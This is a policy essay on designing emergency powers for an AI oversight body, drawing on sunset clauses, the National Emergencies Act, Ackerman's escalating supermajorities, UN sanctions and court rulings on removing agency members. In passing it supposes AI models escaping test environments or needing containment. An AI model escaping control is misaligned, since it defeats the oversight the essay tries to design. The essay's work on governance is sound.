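The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required plants with dangerous chemicals to keep security plans and let federal inspectors check them. Congress authorised the programme in 2006 as a temporary measure and kept extending it. On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. In the Senate, Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to passing it without a full debate, and there was no time left for one. The programme expired on 28 July and had still not been restored two years later.

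When the programme lapsed, about 3,200 high-risk plants no longer had to meet its standards. The agency that ran it could no longer inspect them or check the names of people with access to the chemicals against the government's terrorist watch list. It had been finding at least one security gap in more than a third of its inspections. There is no known attack that the programme would have prevented, but such attacks are so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence that it was unnecessary. The House had supported keeping the programme almost unanimously, so it is also hard to describe the lapse as a decision by the people's representatives.

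The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they share details of cyber threats with the government or one another. Its ten-year sunset clause took effect at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since extended the law for short periods, with gaps between them. Paul again held up a long renewal, this time as chairman of the committee responsible. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he told reporters he would support one if it included his amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The committee's senior Democrat said Paul had not let any long-term extension advance.

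The harm seems to have been modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in the sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. His organisation benefits from the law, so he had an incentive to describe the damage as worse. But existing members already had contracts and habits of working together, and a longer lapse or a serious lawsuit might have had a larger effect.

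Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the law was due to expire again on 11 December 2026. Thirty-five business groups were asking for a ten-year renewal, partly because AI systems can now find and exploit software weaknesses quickly. The House version of the defence bill included a ten-year extension, but the Senate version did not.

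The objection is strong for the chemical standards, where protection depended on federal inspectors who lost their authority overnight. It is weaker for information sharing, which private companies could continue at somewhat greater legal risk. Both laws are closer to the routine work of an AI oversight body, such as testing models and collecting incident reports, than to an emergency order to shut something down. A legislature could make that routine work permanent and apply the sunset clause only to the power to issue emergency orders. If a deadlock then caused that power to lapse, officials would still be watching for the danger and could explain to legislators why they needed the power back.

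Both lapses also depended on one senator. Someone who can block a vote can keep a bad power in force if it has no sunset clause, but if it has one, they can end a good power or threaten to end it in exchange for something else. A guaranteed vote would remove this leverage in both cases. If the rules brought any renewal bill to the floor of each house by a fixed day, with time for amendments, a chairman could oppose it but could not stop others from voting on it.

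### What separates a working sunset from a ritual one

Canada's sunset clause and Northern Ireland's were similar on paper. Canada's worked because ministers in a minority government needed opposition votes. Drafters cannot guarantee a minority government, but they can avoid leaving renewal to a minister's order, which a disciplined majority will approve in an evening. Even a party with a majority can fail to renew a power. In 2026 one party controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency, and section 702 lapsed anyway, because some members of that party cared about the issue more than they feared their leaders.

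What members know when they vote seems to matter nearly as much. Congress renewed Section 215 easily while its main use was secret, and the 2015 vote was different because that use was public. An agency's own report is unlikely to produce that kind of change. In Texas, staff review the agencies and recommend abolition often enough that agencies have to take them seriously. Shackleton and Jellicoe, who reviewed Britain's anti-terrorism laws, had to assume that such laws were still needed. For an emergency power over AI, reviewers would need access to the agency's evidence, and the law should require a new written determination, based on current evidence, that the danger still exists.

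Legislatures should also vote on renewal separately. When leaders attach renewal of a power to a defence or budget bill, members who want the rest of the bill have to accept the power too, and nobody can tell afterwards how many supported it. A separate bill could still pass easily, as many did after 2001, but each member would have to defend a recorded vote on the power.

The best interval between renewals is harder to determine. Six months was too short for British MPs to learn much between votes on the Coronavirus Act, and by the third vote renewal was a formality. The ten-day extension of section 702 only allowed negotiations to continue. A twelve-year interval, as in Texas, would let an emergency body acquire clients and a settled workforce before its first real review. One or two years seems reasonable for a power over AI, because reviewers would have time to collect evidence and the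 technology will have changed considerably by then. No study has compared intervals closely enough for anyone to be confident about this.

Finally, the clause should specify what happens to orders already in force. If they all end when the power expires, legislators who doubt the power may renew it just to avoid chaos. If they continue without limit, as investigations did under the expired Patriot Act powers, officials can issue as many orders as possible before the deadline. A fixed transition period would deal with both problems. Officials could issue no new orders after the power expired, but existing ones could last for, say, ninety days while courts or a permanent regulator decided which restrictions had another legal basis.

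## Who should be able to declare, extend and end the emergency?

A sunset clause is a weak check when the people who use a power also control the vote to renew it, as Northern Ireland's ministers did in the 1920s. A law can give the decisions to declare, extend and end an emergency to different people, and giving all three to whoever holds the power has long gone badly.

### Rome's six-month dictators

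When the Senate of the Roman Republic thought a crisis needed a single commander, it asked the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, and because he was handing his authority to somebody else, he had every reason to refuse unless the danger was real. The dictator served for six months at most, and nobody could renew his term. He commanded the army and could put people to death, but he could not judge civil cases or start a foreign war, and he depended on the Senate for money.

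Romans appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and by the traditional account none overstayed his term. Historians wrote much of that account long after the events, so it deserves some suspicion. Still, the office did not turn into a monarchy in that period, and Romans stopped using it after 202 BC.

Sulla revived the Roman dictatorship in 82 BC, after his army had taken Rome in a civil war. Another official formally named him dictator under a special law, but the law set no time limit and let him rewrite the constitution. He eventually resigned voluntarily. Julius Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC and received it for ten years in 46 BC. Early in 44 BC he received it for life, a few weeks before a group of senators murdered him.

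The officials who named Sulla and Caesar dictator could not refuse, so the rule against self-appointment had become a formality. The six-month limit was easier to police because anyone could count the months, but it could not stop a commander who had an army in the city and wanted to stay in power longer.

The constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman admires the Roman arrangement but thinks modern countries cannot copy it, because voters choose experienced leaders and it would be odd to replace a Winston Churchill with a temporary dictator at the worst point of a crisis. That objection is much weaker for a specialised body, because a legislature could let one official declare an AI emergency and appoint another to run the response for a single fixed term without displacing a president or prime minister.

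### How Taiwan's emergency kept its own voters in office

Taiwan's Temporary Provisions lasted 43 years because the assembly that renewed them benefited from them. In April 1948, during the Chinese civil war, the National Assembly of the Republic of China amended the constitution to let President Chiang Kai-shek take emergency measures with only his cabinet's approval. The assembly meant the provisions to last about three years. Chiang's government lost the war and retreated to Taiwan, and in 1954 the assembly extended the provisions indefinitely. In 1960 it used them to exempt the president from the two-term limit, and Chiang stayed in office until he died in 1975.

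Voters had elected the assembly's members in 1947, mostly in mainland provinces that the government no longer ruled. The government could not hold new elections there, so most of the members kept their seats for decades. They elected the president, and the president decided when the communist rebellion was officially over. The emergency kept both the president and the members in office, so neither had a reason to end it.

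The assembly repealed the provisions in April 1991, after large student protests and a court ruling that the old members had to retire by the end of that year. President Lee Teng-hui supported the repeal even though it reduced his own powers. As with Byron Price at the Office of Censorship, it helped that the person in charge wanted to give up power, but people drafting emergency rules can't count on that.

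An AI emergency law could repeat Taiwan's mistake on a small scale if it required the emergency office's own advisory board to certify each year that the danger continued. The board's members would then be voting on whether to keep their own positions.

### How American presidents came to control the ending

A US Senate committee had found four obsolete emergencies still in force. In 1973 it called the difficulty of ending emergency powers a "2,000-year-old problem" that the United States had not solved. The committee had set out to study only the emergency President Truman declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Agencies still relied on such powers, for example to justify domestic surveillance by the FBI.

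The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that rested on the old declarations but left the emergency statutes themselves for future presidents to use. POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight, lists the Act's three original safeguards in its *Fact Sheet*. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress would consider every six months whether to end it. Congress could also end it at any time by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. Senator Frank Church, a leader of the 1973 inquiry, relied on this last safeguard, and LegBranch's *The National Emergencies Act of 1976* quotes his assurance that Congress could use it to terminate "any declaration of an emergency".

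The yearly expiry was never much of a check, because the president can renew an emergency without anyone's approval by publishing a notice and informing Congress. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy. The hostages came home in January 1981. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list from June 2026, shows that emergency still in effect, last renewed in November 2025. Later presidents had other reasons for sanctions on Iran, some of which may have been good, but Congress never had to vote on whether they justified continuing the emergency.

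Congress mostly ignored the six-month reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee met for two consecutive reviews of the Iran emergency in 1980 and decided both times that Congress need not end it. The report found no public record of another such meeting until the 2005–2006 Congress. The Act requires each chamber to "meet to consider a vote", but the emergency continues even if they don't.

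Congress lost the power to end a national emergency by concurrent resolution because of an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the country. The House of Representatives voted to cancel that decision under a law that allowed either chamber to do so. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot take such a legally binding action unless both chambers pass it and present it to the president. That made the National Emergencies Act's procedure unconstitutional too. In August 1985 Congress replaced "concurrent resolution" with "joint resolution" in the act, according to the notes to the U.S. Code on GovInfo. A president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, concludes that the response to *Chadha* shifted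 power significantly to the executive.

If every member votes, the two-thirds needed to override a veto is 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. A president who wants to keep an emergency in force therefore needs the support of only 146 representatives or 34 senators.

In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused most of the money. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Under the 1976 wording of the National Emergencies Act, those votes would have ended it. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. By February 2025, members of Congress had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service, and only one had become law. It ended the Covid-19 emergency in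 April 2023, about a month before President Biden had planned to end it himself.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which limits a president's ability to fight without Congress's approval, has the same weakness. Its text still requires the president to withdraw forces if Congress so directs by concurrent resolution, but according to the House's manual of rules, this clause should be read in the light of *Chadha*. In July 2026 the House voted 214 to 208 to halt military action in Iran, the second such vote (Jalonick, *House again passes resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*, 2026). Four Republicans joined the Democrats, but the resolution was not legally binding (Grisales, *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war*, 2026).

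Congress could regain its check without a legislative veto if emergencies expired by default. Several reform bills since 2019 would end a declared emergency after 30 days unless both chambers approved it. This is constitutional after *Chadha* because the president would need Congress to pass a measure. The same rule would suit an AI emergency power, and it would not delay the response, since officials could still act on the first day.

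### Legislatures that can act alone

South Korea's constitution gives its legislature the power that Congress lost in 1983. The president must lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it, and cannot veto the demand.

President Yoon Suk Yeol tested that rule on 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. and accused his opponents of working against the state. The new military command banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and soldiers forced their way into its building. Some members climbed the fences to get in while staff blocked corridors with furniture. At about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members voted to end martial law, and nobody voted against. Yoon took more than three hours to announce that he would comply. The Assembly impeached him eleven days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April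 2025.

The rule worked partly because Yoon's opponents held 192 seats. The vote needed 151, so it didn't depend on the 18 members of his own party who voted for it. With a loyal majority, he might have kept martial law for much longer. The rule also worked because many soldiers were reluctant to use force and enough members reached the chamber in time. Drafters elsewhere could rely less on luck by letting members vote remotely if they cannot meet safely, and by ending the emergency at the moment of the vote instead of waiting for the president's announcement.

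South Africa's constitution requires repeated parliamentary votes to continue an emergency. A declaration lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which it may do for up to three months at a time after a public debate. The first extension needs a majority of all members (201 of 400), and every later one needs 60 percent (240). The courts can also rule on whether the declaration was valid. South Africans had good reason to make these rules strict, because the apartheid government had kept the country under a state of emergency for most of the late 1980s, with the president renewing it each year.

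No president had used the new provisions when the pandemic arrived. In March 2020 the government instead declared a "national state of disaster" under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it a month at a time without asking the Assembly. The choice may have been innocent, since the disaster law fitted a pandemic well and did not allow the government to suspend constitutional rights. But it also let the state of disaster run for just over two years without the demanding votes that the new provisions required. Parliament's sunset clause likewise did not cover England's lockdowns, because the government had imposed them under a different law.

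### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman took South Africa's idea further in 2004. Writing about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he worried that politicians would turn each panic into permanent restrictions. He proposed letting the executive act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not in session. The emergency would then lapse unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would need a larger majority than the last.

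In a chamber of 435 members, with everyone present, the numbers work out like this:

| Period | Share needed | Votes to continue | Opponents who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two or three months | Majority | 218 | 218 |
| Next two months | 60 percent | 261 | 175 |
| Next two months | 70 percent | 305 | 131 |
| Each two months after that | 80 percent | 348 | 88 |

The last column follows from the one before it. If 88 members vote against an extension, only 347 are left, one short of the required 80 percent. So after six or seven months, about a fifth of the chamber could end the emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president and 146 representatives can keep an emergency going against the wishes of the other 289.

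Ackerman gives several reasons for the rising thresholds. A government that keeps winning by a bare majority can make the emergency seem normal, and a ruling party can campaign on it. If the government will soon need its opponents' votes, it has a reason to use its powers mildly. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it at the start, when opposing it would be politically dangerous, and change sides later without looking careless. After an emergency lapses, Ackerman would lower the threshold for declaring a new one in steps on the same schedule, so that a government could not let one emergency expire and declare another the next day with a simple majority. And because legislators need facts to vote on, he would give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency.

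Tribe and Gudridge (2004) argued in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* that the proposal was at most an interesting thought experiment. Some of their objections concern terrorism and detention, but several also apply to AI.

They complain that Ackerman leaves the emergency powers vague. He often writes as though the main one is mass detention, but elsewhere he allows an open-ended list of measures. This is a serious flaw, because legislators voting on whether to continue the emergency would not know exactly which powers they were extending. An AI law could avoid it by listing the orders that officials may issue.

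They also argue that the proposal gives governments broad powers for a short time, when preventing attacks mostly takes patient, undramatic work such as translating and comparing information. They call the emergency regime "short when it needs to be long". In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman (2004) worried most about a second attack soon after the first, when nobody knows what may happen next. Tribe and Gudridge replied that in nearly three years since September 2001, terrorists had mostly struck in several places almost at once or at widely separated times. Both concerns are reasonable for AI. Containing an escaped system could take days, but evaluating new models has no obvious end, so an escalating vote makes sense only for the containment powers.

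Another objection is that once the law has a category called "emergency", politicians will find it hard not to use it. Tribe and Gudridge imagine an attack on a shopping mall that kills a dozen people. Most legislators might privately think it does not justify emergency powers, but few would want to tell the victims' families so. Ackerman raised this risk himself, but they say he never resolved it. Rising vote thresholds don't address it, because the first vote is the easiest. A narrow trigger would help more. It would require a written finding about a particular AI system, which others could later compare with the facts.

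Tribe and Gudridge add that Ackerman's emergencies would not be very rare. They think that if an attack came every five years and each led to a six-month emergency, the country would spend a very large share of its time in a state of emergency. That share would be 10 percent, which is smaller than they imply, though it would grow quickly if attacks came more often.

They worry most that if emergency rules stand outside ordinary constitutional law, lawyers can later treat whatever happened under them as irrelevant. The country could then forget how officials once justified something terrible, and the wrong would no longer serve as a warning. Ackerman, by contrast, wanted the separation to stop courts from stretching ordinary law to fit a crisis and leaving it stretched afterward. An AI body could partly address both concerns if it published its reasons for every order once the danger had passed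 and its orders set no precedent for ordinary regulation.

Rising thresholds have two further problems. An 80 percent rule lets 88 members block an extension, and they may use that power to demand something unrelated to the emergency, much as single senators have done with expiring security laws. In the United States, the thresholds would probably be set by statute, which a later Congress could change by simple majority with the president's signature. Tribe and Gudridge also doubt that a statute can impose supermajority rules on Congress. Even so, a government that had to repeal a safeguard in public to keep its powers would suffer politically.

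### The reverse veto

International emergency measures can be even harder to end. A decision of the United Nations Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). Ending a measure normally takes another decision, so any permanent member can keep a measure in force by vetoing its end. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, credits the lawyer David Caron with naming this power the "reverse veto".

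The sanctions on Iraq are the best-known example. In August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned almost all trade with it and set no end date. After the Gulf War, two paragraphs of Resolution 687 of April 1991 set different conditions for lifting the ban. Under one, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, mainly oil, would end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons and the UN had set up a compensation fund. Under the other, the Council would review the ban on selling to Iraq every 60 days, considering the Iraqi government's policies and its compliance with "all relevant resolutions".

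*Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions* (Graham-Brown 1995) describes how, by early 1995, the permanent members were reading these terms in incompatible ways. Russia, France and China thought Iraq was close to meeting the condition on oil, though France and Russia had an interest in that reading because they wanted Iraqi business. The United States and Britain insisted that all the sanctions should stay until Iraq had complied with every resolution, including one about the treatment of its own people that contained no precise test of compliance. The chief weapons inspector, Rolf Ekeus, reported that monitoring was in place but that he doubted Iraq's account of its past programmes, and each side quoted him in support. American officials made clear that they would keep the sanctions even if that obviously meant "moving the goalposts".

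The sanctions lasted until May 2003, when a resolution ended them two months after the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. According to the Global Policy Forum, a group that monitors the UN, the United States and Britain had used their veto power to keep them in force. UN News' *Iraq* (2010) reports that the Council did not end the remaining weapons measures from the Kuwait crisis until December 2010. Galbraith points out that the reverse veto also protected the Gulf War resolutions from repeal, and the United States cited them as a legal justification for the 2003 invasion.

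The sanctions on Iraq may have partly worked, since nobody found banned weapons there after the invasion. But a government that expects no relief for complying has less reason to comply, or to prove that it has. Similarly, a company whose AI model is suspended would have little reason to pay for repairs or show officials its test results if it believed they would find a new objection after each repair.

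Around 2000, the Council began putting end dates on some of its sanctions. *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette 2002) described the end of unlimited sanctions in the Council's recent practice. The twelve-month arms embargo that the Council imposed on Ethiopia and Eritrea in May 2000 lapsed the following May, after the two countries had made peace. In March 2001 the Council limited several sanctions on Liberia to about a year and committed to considering whether Liberia had complied before extending them. It then renewed the main ones for years. The sanctions it imposed on Iran between 2006 and 2010 again had no end date.

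Without a time limit, one permanent member of the Security Council can veto an end to sanctions. A time limit instead lets one permanent member end sanctions that the other four want to renew, just as a sunset clause lets a senator who can block a vote end a law. In 1993, Caron suggested that a resolution could avoid both outcomes by letting a large majority of the Council end the sanctions, with no veto. This would give the ten elected members a real say.

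Negotiators found another solution for the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The United States and its allies would not lift sanctions if Russia or China could later veto their return. So under Resolution 2231, any state in the agreement could notify the Security Council that it believed another was seriously breaking its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief, which any permanent member could veto. France, Germany and Britain used the procedure in August 2025. Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025) reports that only four members voted to continue the relief that September. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reports that a Russian and Chinese attempt to delay the sanctions by six months also failed.

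The Iranian procedure brought restrictions back, but drafters can use the same device to remove them. Galbraith identifies three choices in designing it: who can trigger it, what standard they must apply, and how long it takes to work. Resolution 2231 set a low bar, requiring only one state's belief and thirty days. A stricter 1995 resolution on the former Yugoslavia ended an arms embargo in stages after the UN secretary-general reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had all signed the Dayton peace accords, a fact anyone could check. Galbraith would like the Council to use such clauses more often, but with a higher bar than one state's opinion.

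Emergency orders against individual AI models could work this way, since no legislature has time to vote on each one. Suppose an agency suspends a model because it can escape from a test environment. The order could lapse thirty days after two independent laboratories report that the repaired version can no longer escape, unless the agency persuades a court that they are wrong. Requiring two laboratories would make it harder for a developer to get a favorable report by choosing a sympathetic one. The agency could still suspend a model within hours, but it would not decide alone whether the developer had fixed the problem.

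## Who should sit on the body, and who should be able to remove them?

Splitting up the decisions to declare, extend and end an emergency does little good if one person can replace everyone who makes them, or if nobody can replace any of them. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its forerunner from 1924 until he died in 1972. Several presidents considered replacing him but none did, partly because they feared what was in his files. *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* (Blacksberg, 2026) discusses the opposite case, in which President Trump removed every member of a bipartisan body that helps states run elections.

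### What each rule prevents

When a body has several members, it is harder for one official to act alone or hide something. In 1956 one of the Atomic Energy Commission's five members disclosed the safety experts' doubts about the Detroit reactor. If the commission had had a single head, no colleague could have done that. But a group decides more slowly, because its members need time to meet and argue. A law can reduce the delay by letting the chair issue an emergency order alone, which lapses after, say, a week unless a majority of the members confirms it.

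Fixed terms and limits on reappointment stop officials from staying for decades. After Hoover, Congress limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. An official who can serve only one term also doesn't have to please whoever would decide on a second. But in 2011 Congress made an exception to let Robert Mueller stay two more years, and a president can still dismiss a director early, as Trump did with James Comey in 2017.

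Staggered terms stop one president from choosing all the members at once. How well they do this depends on the number of seats and the length of the terms. With five seats and five-year terms, as at the Atomic Energy Commission, one seat comes up each year, so a new president can fill a majority by the third year. The Federal Reserve's board has seven seats and fourteen-year terms, so one seat comes up every two years and a president needs eight years to fill four. Members often leave early, so presidents get more appointments than these schedules provide.

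Staggered terms suit a body that will last, but an emergency AI body is meant to close. If it expires after two or three years, the president who sets it up will choose all its members. A single term that ends with the body would be simpler, but other rules would have to stop the president from filling it with allies.

One such rule bars more than three of the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from belonging to the same party. The rule doesn't guarantee the other party any seats, since a president can leave them empty, and it doesn't guarantee expertise. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in his opinion in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), describes how William Humphrey joined the FTC in 1925. Humphrey was a former congressman whose main qualifications seem to have been party loyalty and perhaps his close ties to the lumber industry, which the FTC had recently investigated.

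Letting several institutions choose members is probably a better safeguard than balancing members by party. South Korea's Constitutional Court has nine seats, and the president, the National Assembly and the chief justice each choose three judges. When the court ruled on President Yoon's impeachment in April 2025, all eight sitting judges voted to remove him, including one he had chosen. But three seats were empty when the Assembly impeached him, and removal needed six votes, so a single judge could have blocked his removal until an acting president filled two of the seats.

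American law allows much less of this. Congress originally let its own leaders choose four of the six voting members of the Federal Election Commission, but in 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that officials with the commission's enforcement powers must be appointed as the Constitution prescribes. The president would therefore have to nominate the head of an AI body, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee.

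### The dollar-a-year men

Borrowed staff made the War Industries Board easier to close, but employers who lend staff may have an interest in the body's decisions. American war agencies borrowed hundreds of executives in both world wars. The government paid many of them one dollar a year, because the law restricted unpaid work for the government, and their companies kept paying their salaries.

In 1917, committees of businessmen advised the Council of National Defense on what to buy, and some of them sold those goods. That August, Congress barred people from influencing government contracts in which they had an interest, and the government soon dissolved the committees. Industries then formed their own committees to represent sellers. The War Industries Board's officials bargained with these committees, although many of the officials came from the same trades.

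The argument returned in January 1942, when a Senate committee led by Harry Truman objected to dollar-a-year men because it thought they would favour large companies like their own, often without meaning to. Donald Nelson, the former Sears executive whom President Roosevelt had just put in charge of war production, replied that he could not get the experts he needed on government pay, since men used to large salaries had mortgages and other commitments to match. The senators still disliked the practice but gave way because Nelson was responsible for the results.

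Nelson's problem is worse in AI, where much of the relevant expertise is in a handful of companies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had an AI Safety and Security Board to advise its secretary, as DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* sets out. Its first members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. They understood the technology, but they would have had a conflict of interest in deciding whether to suspend a competitor's model or one of their own.

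The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered created in 2021 to investigate major computer intrusions, had a more careful mixture of roughly 20 members from government and the private sector. In 2024 it reported that Chinese hackers' theft of American officials' emails from Microsoft had been preventable, and it criticised the company's security culture. So a board with industry members can be tough on a powerful company. But Greene, who helped design the board and later sat on it, says in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025) that members often had to withdraw from cases because of their connections. Greene would let the board add temporary voting members to fill the gaps. Government Executive's *Senators urge DHS to reinstate disbanded cyber review board* (2025) reports a Republican lawmaker's worry that the selection of members was opaque and that some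 might investigate their competitors.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recounts how professional accounting bodies ran the committee that set international accounting standards from 1973 until 2001, when a new board replaced it. Members of the new board worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. This arrangement deals with the conflict of interest, but it also produces full-time staff with careers to protect, which a temporary body should avoid.

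An AI body could get some industry expertise and some independence by separating advice from votes. Engineers on loan from AI companies could test a model and put their findings in writing. The people voting on the order would come from universities, government laboratories or the courts, and would have posts there to return to. The companies would still influence the findings, but they would have to persuade people with no stake in the companies.

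### Trump v. Slaughter and the Federal Reserve

American law usually protected members of such bodies by letting the president remove them only for cause, until *Trump v. Slaughter* ended that protection in June 2026 for the FTC and probably for dozens of similar agencies. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who needs deputies to carry out the laws and can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. He relied on the First Congress, which in 1789 accepted that the president could remove department heads. The 1935 precedent had allowed the protection by treating the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that the FTC's work of writing binding rules, penalising companies and suing them is all executive.

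The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) highlights the Court's broad test, under which an agency that carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties is using executive power. An order to switch off a company's model would plainly meet that test. Drafters who wrote for-cause protection into an AI law anyway might also put the body's orders at risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) notes that the Court did not decide how its ruling affects actions that protected agencies had already taken.

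Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that the founders and early judges held a wider range of views than the majority admits. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes her charge that the ruling gives presidents "a license to act in defiance of those very laws" that they must carry out.

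Roberts's best point is that when the president controls an agency, voters know whom to blame and no official can become entrenched as Hoover did. This addresses one kind of entrenchment, but it is less persuasive for a body whose evidence is mostly secret, because voters cannot judge an order they know little about, and they vote on a president only every four years. Presidential control also leaves a president free to dismiss officials who refuse to act against a company he dislikes.

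The Federal Reserve is the exception. The president tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, after another federal official, William Pulte, accused her of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices kept her in office while her case continues. They held that she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond by a set deadline. They also said that a cause for removal must show unfitness for the post, and that a president's wish for a more congenial replacement is not enough. They left the lower courts to determine whether the accusation is true.

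The Court justified the exception by comparing the Federal Reserve to the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, which presidents did not fully control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies seeking protection from removal may need a similar founding-era precedent, which an AI body is unlikely to find. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why monetary policy alone should escape the rule, and that question is hard to answer satisfactorily. Still, the *Cook* procedure is a good model for countries and American states whose constitutions allow job protection, because it gives an honest official time to reply to a pretext while still allowing a bad official to be removed.

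### Two boards that lost their members

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether American intelligence programmes respect people's rights. It has five seats and needs three members to conduct oversight business. In early 2025 Trump pressed its three Democrats to resign and removed them, leaving only one member, the Republican Beth Williams.

Two of the dismissed members sued, and in May 2025 a trial judge, Reggie Walton, ruled for them. He warned that unlimited removal would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). Six weeks later an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, suspended his ruling. It noted in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that the board's founding law does not explicitly limit removal, and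 that courts infer such a limit only for bodies that decide cases. James (2026) was still arguing the members' case that November in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

The board kept working, which may have been worse than going quiet. It had been down to one member before, in 2017, when its former chairman told The Intercept that it could not conduct business until it had new members (*The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal*, 2017). In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board adopted a policy to keep its work going if that happened again. Williams explained in a talk that staff could keep publishing reports as long as one member remained.

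In April 2026, shortly before section 702 was due to expire, the staff published a report that largely praised the law. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the report's warning that the FBI might miss threats by searching too rarely for Americans' messages. The concern may be fair, since the FBI ran 7,413 such searches in 2025, compared with more than 57,000 in 2023. But when the full board reviewed the law in 2023, it split three to two, and readers could compare the two sides' arguments. The 2026 report carried the name of a bipartisan board but had no dissent, because the board had only one member left.

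The Cyber Safety Review Board lost all its members on 20 January 2025, when a memo from the acting head of DHS ended the membership of every advisory committee in the department, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The article also quotes an outside expert who considered that fairly standard for a new administration. The board was in the middle of investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone companies. Biden's order creating the board stayed in force, although accounts of the memo often say that it dissolved the board. The administration appointed nobody, though a senior official had promised to reconstitute the board "at the right time". By November 2026, Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, was writing about the board as something the country used to have.

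DHS closed its AI board more openly, ending it and seven other bodies from 7 March 2025 through its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). Leaving a board empty is arguably harder to oppose than closing it, since officials can always promise to fill the seats and the board's supporters have no decision to challenge.

None of these bodies could order anyone to do anything, so what happened to them is better evidence about watchdogs than about emergency powers. A president who fires a watchdog's members removes a check on the government. Doing the same to a body that could halt AI models might disable it or leave one loyal member in charge, depending on its quorum rule.

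### What a legislature can still do

Putting a body in a statute protects its existence. DHS's draft law for the cyber board, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have given outside members two-year terms and required them to serve in a personal capacity. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) noted growing interest in putting the board into law, but Congress did not act before the memberships ended. A statute would not have protected the members, though, just as it did not protect members of the Election Assistance Commission or the privacy board.

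Senate confirmation gives legislators a say over appointments but not removals. It can also leave a post empty. Rosenzweig notes that the federal cyber defence agency had been without a leader since January 2025, and that Senate opposition looked set to defeat the latest nominee.

Voting rules are more promising. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, and that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority. On a board divided three to two between the parties, a four-vote rule would require at least one member of the minority party to agree.

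Suppose an AI law requires four votes to extend an emergency order, rather than four-fifths of the members in office. A president who dismisses the two minority members is left with three votes and cannot extend anything. Under the four-fifths rule, the three remaining members could extend any order they liked. A fixed number therefore gives a president who wants to use the power a reason not to purge the body. The president could still replace the dismissed members with loyalists, but the Senate would have to confirm them.

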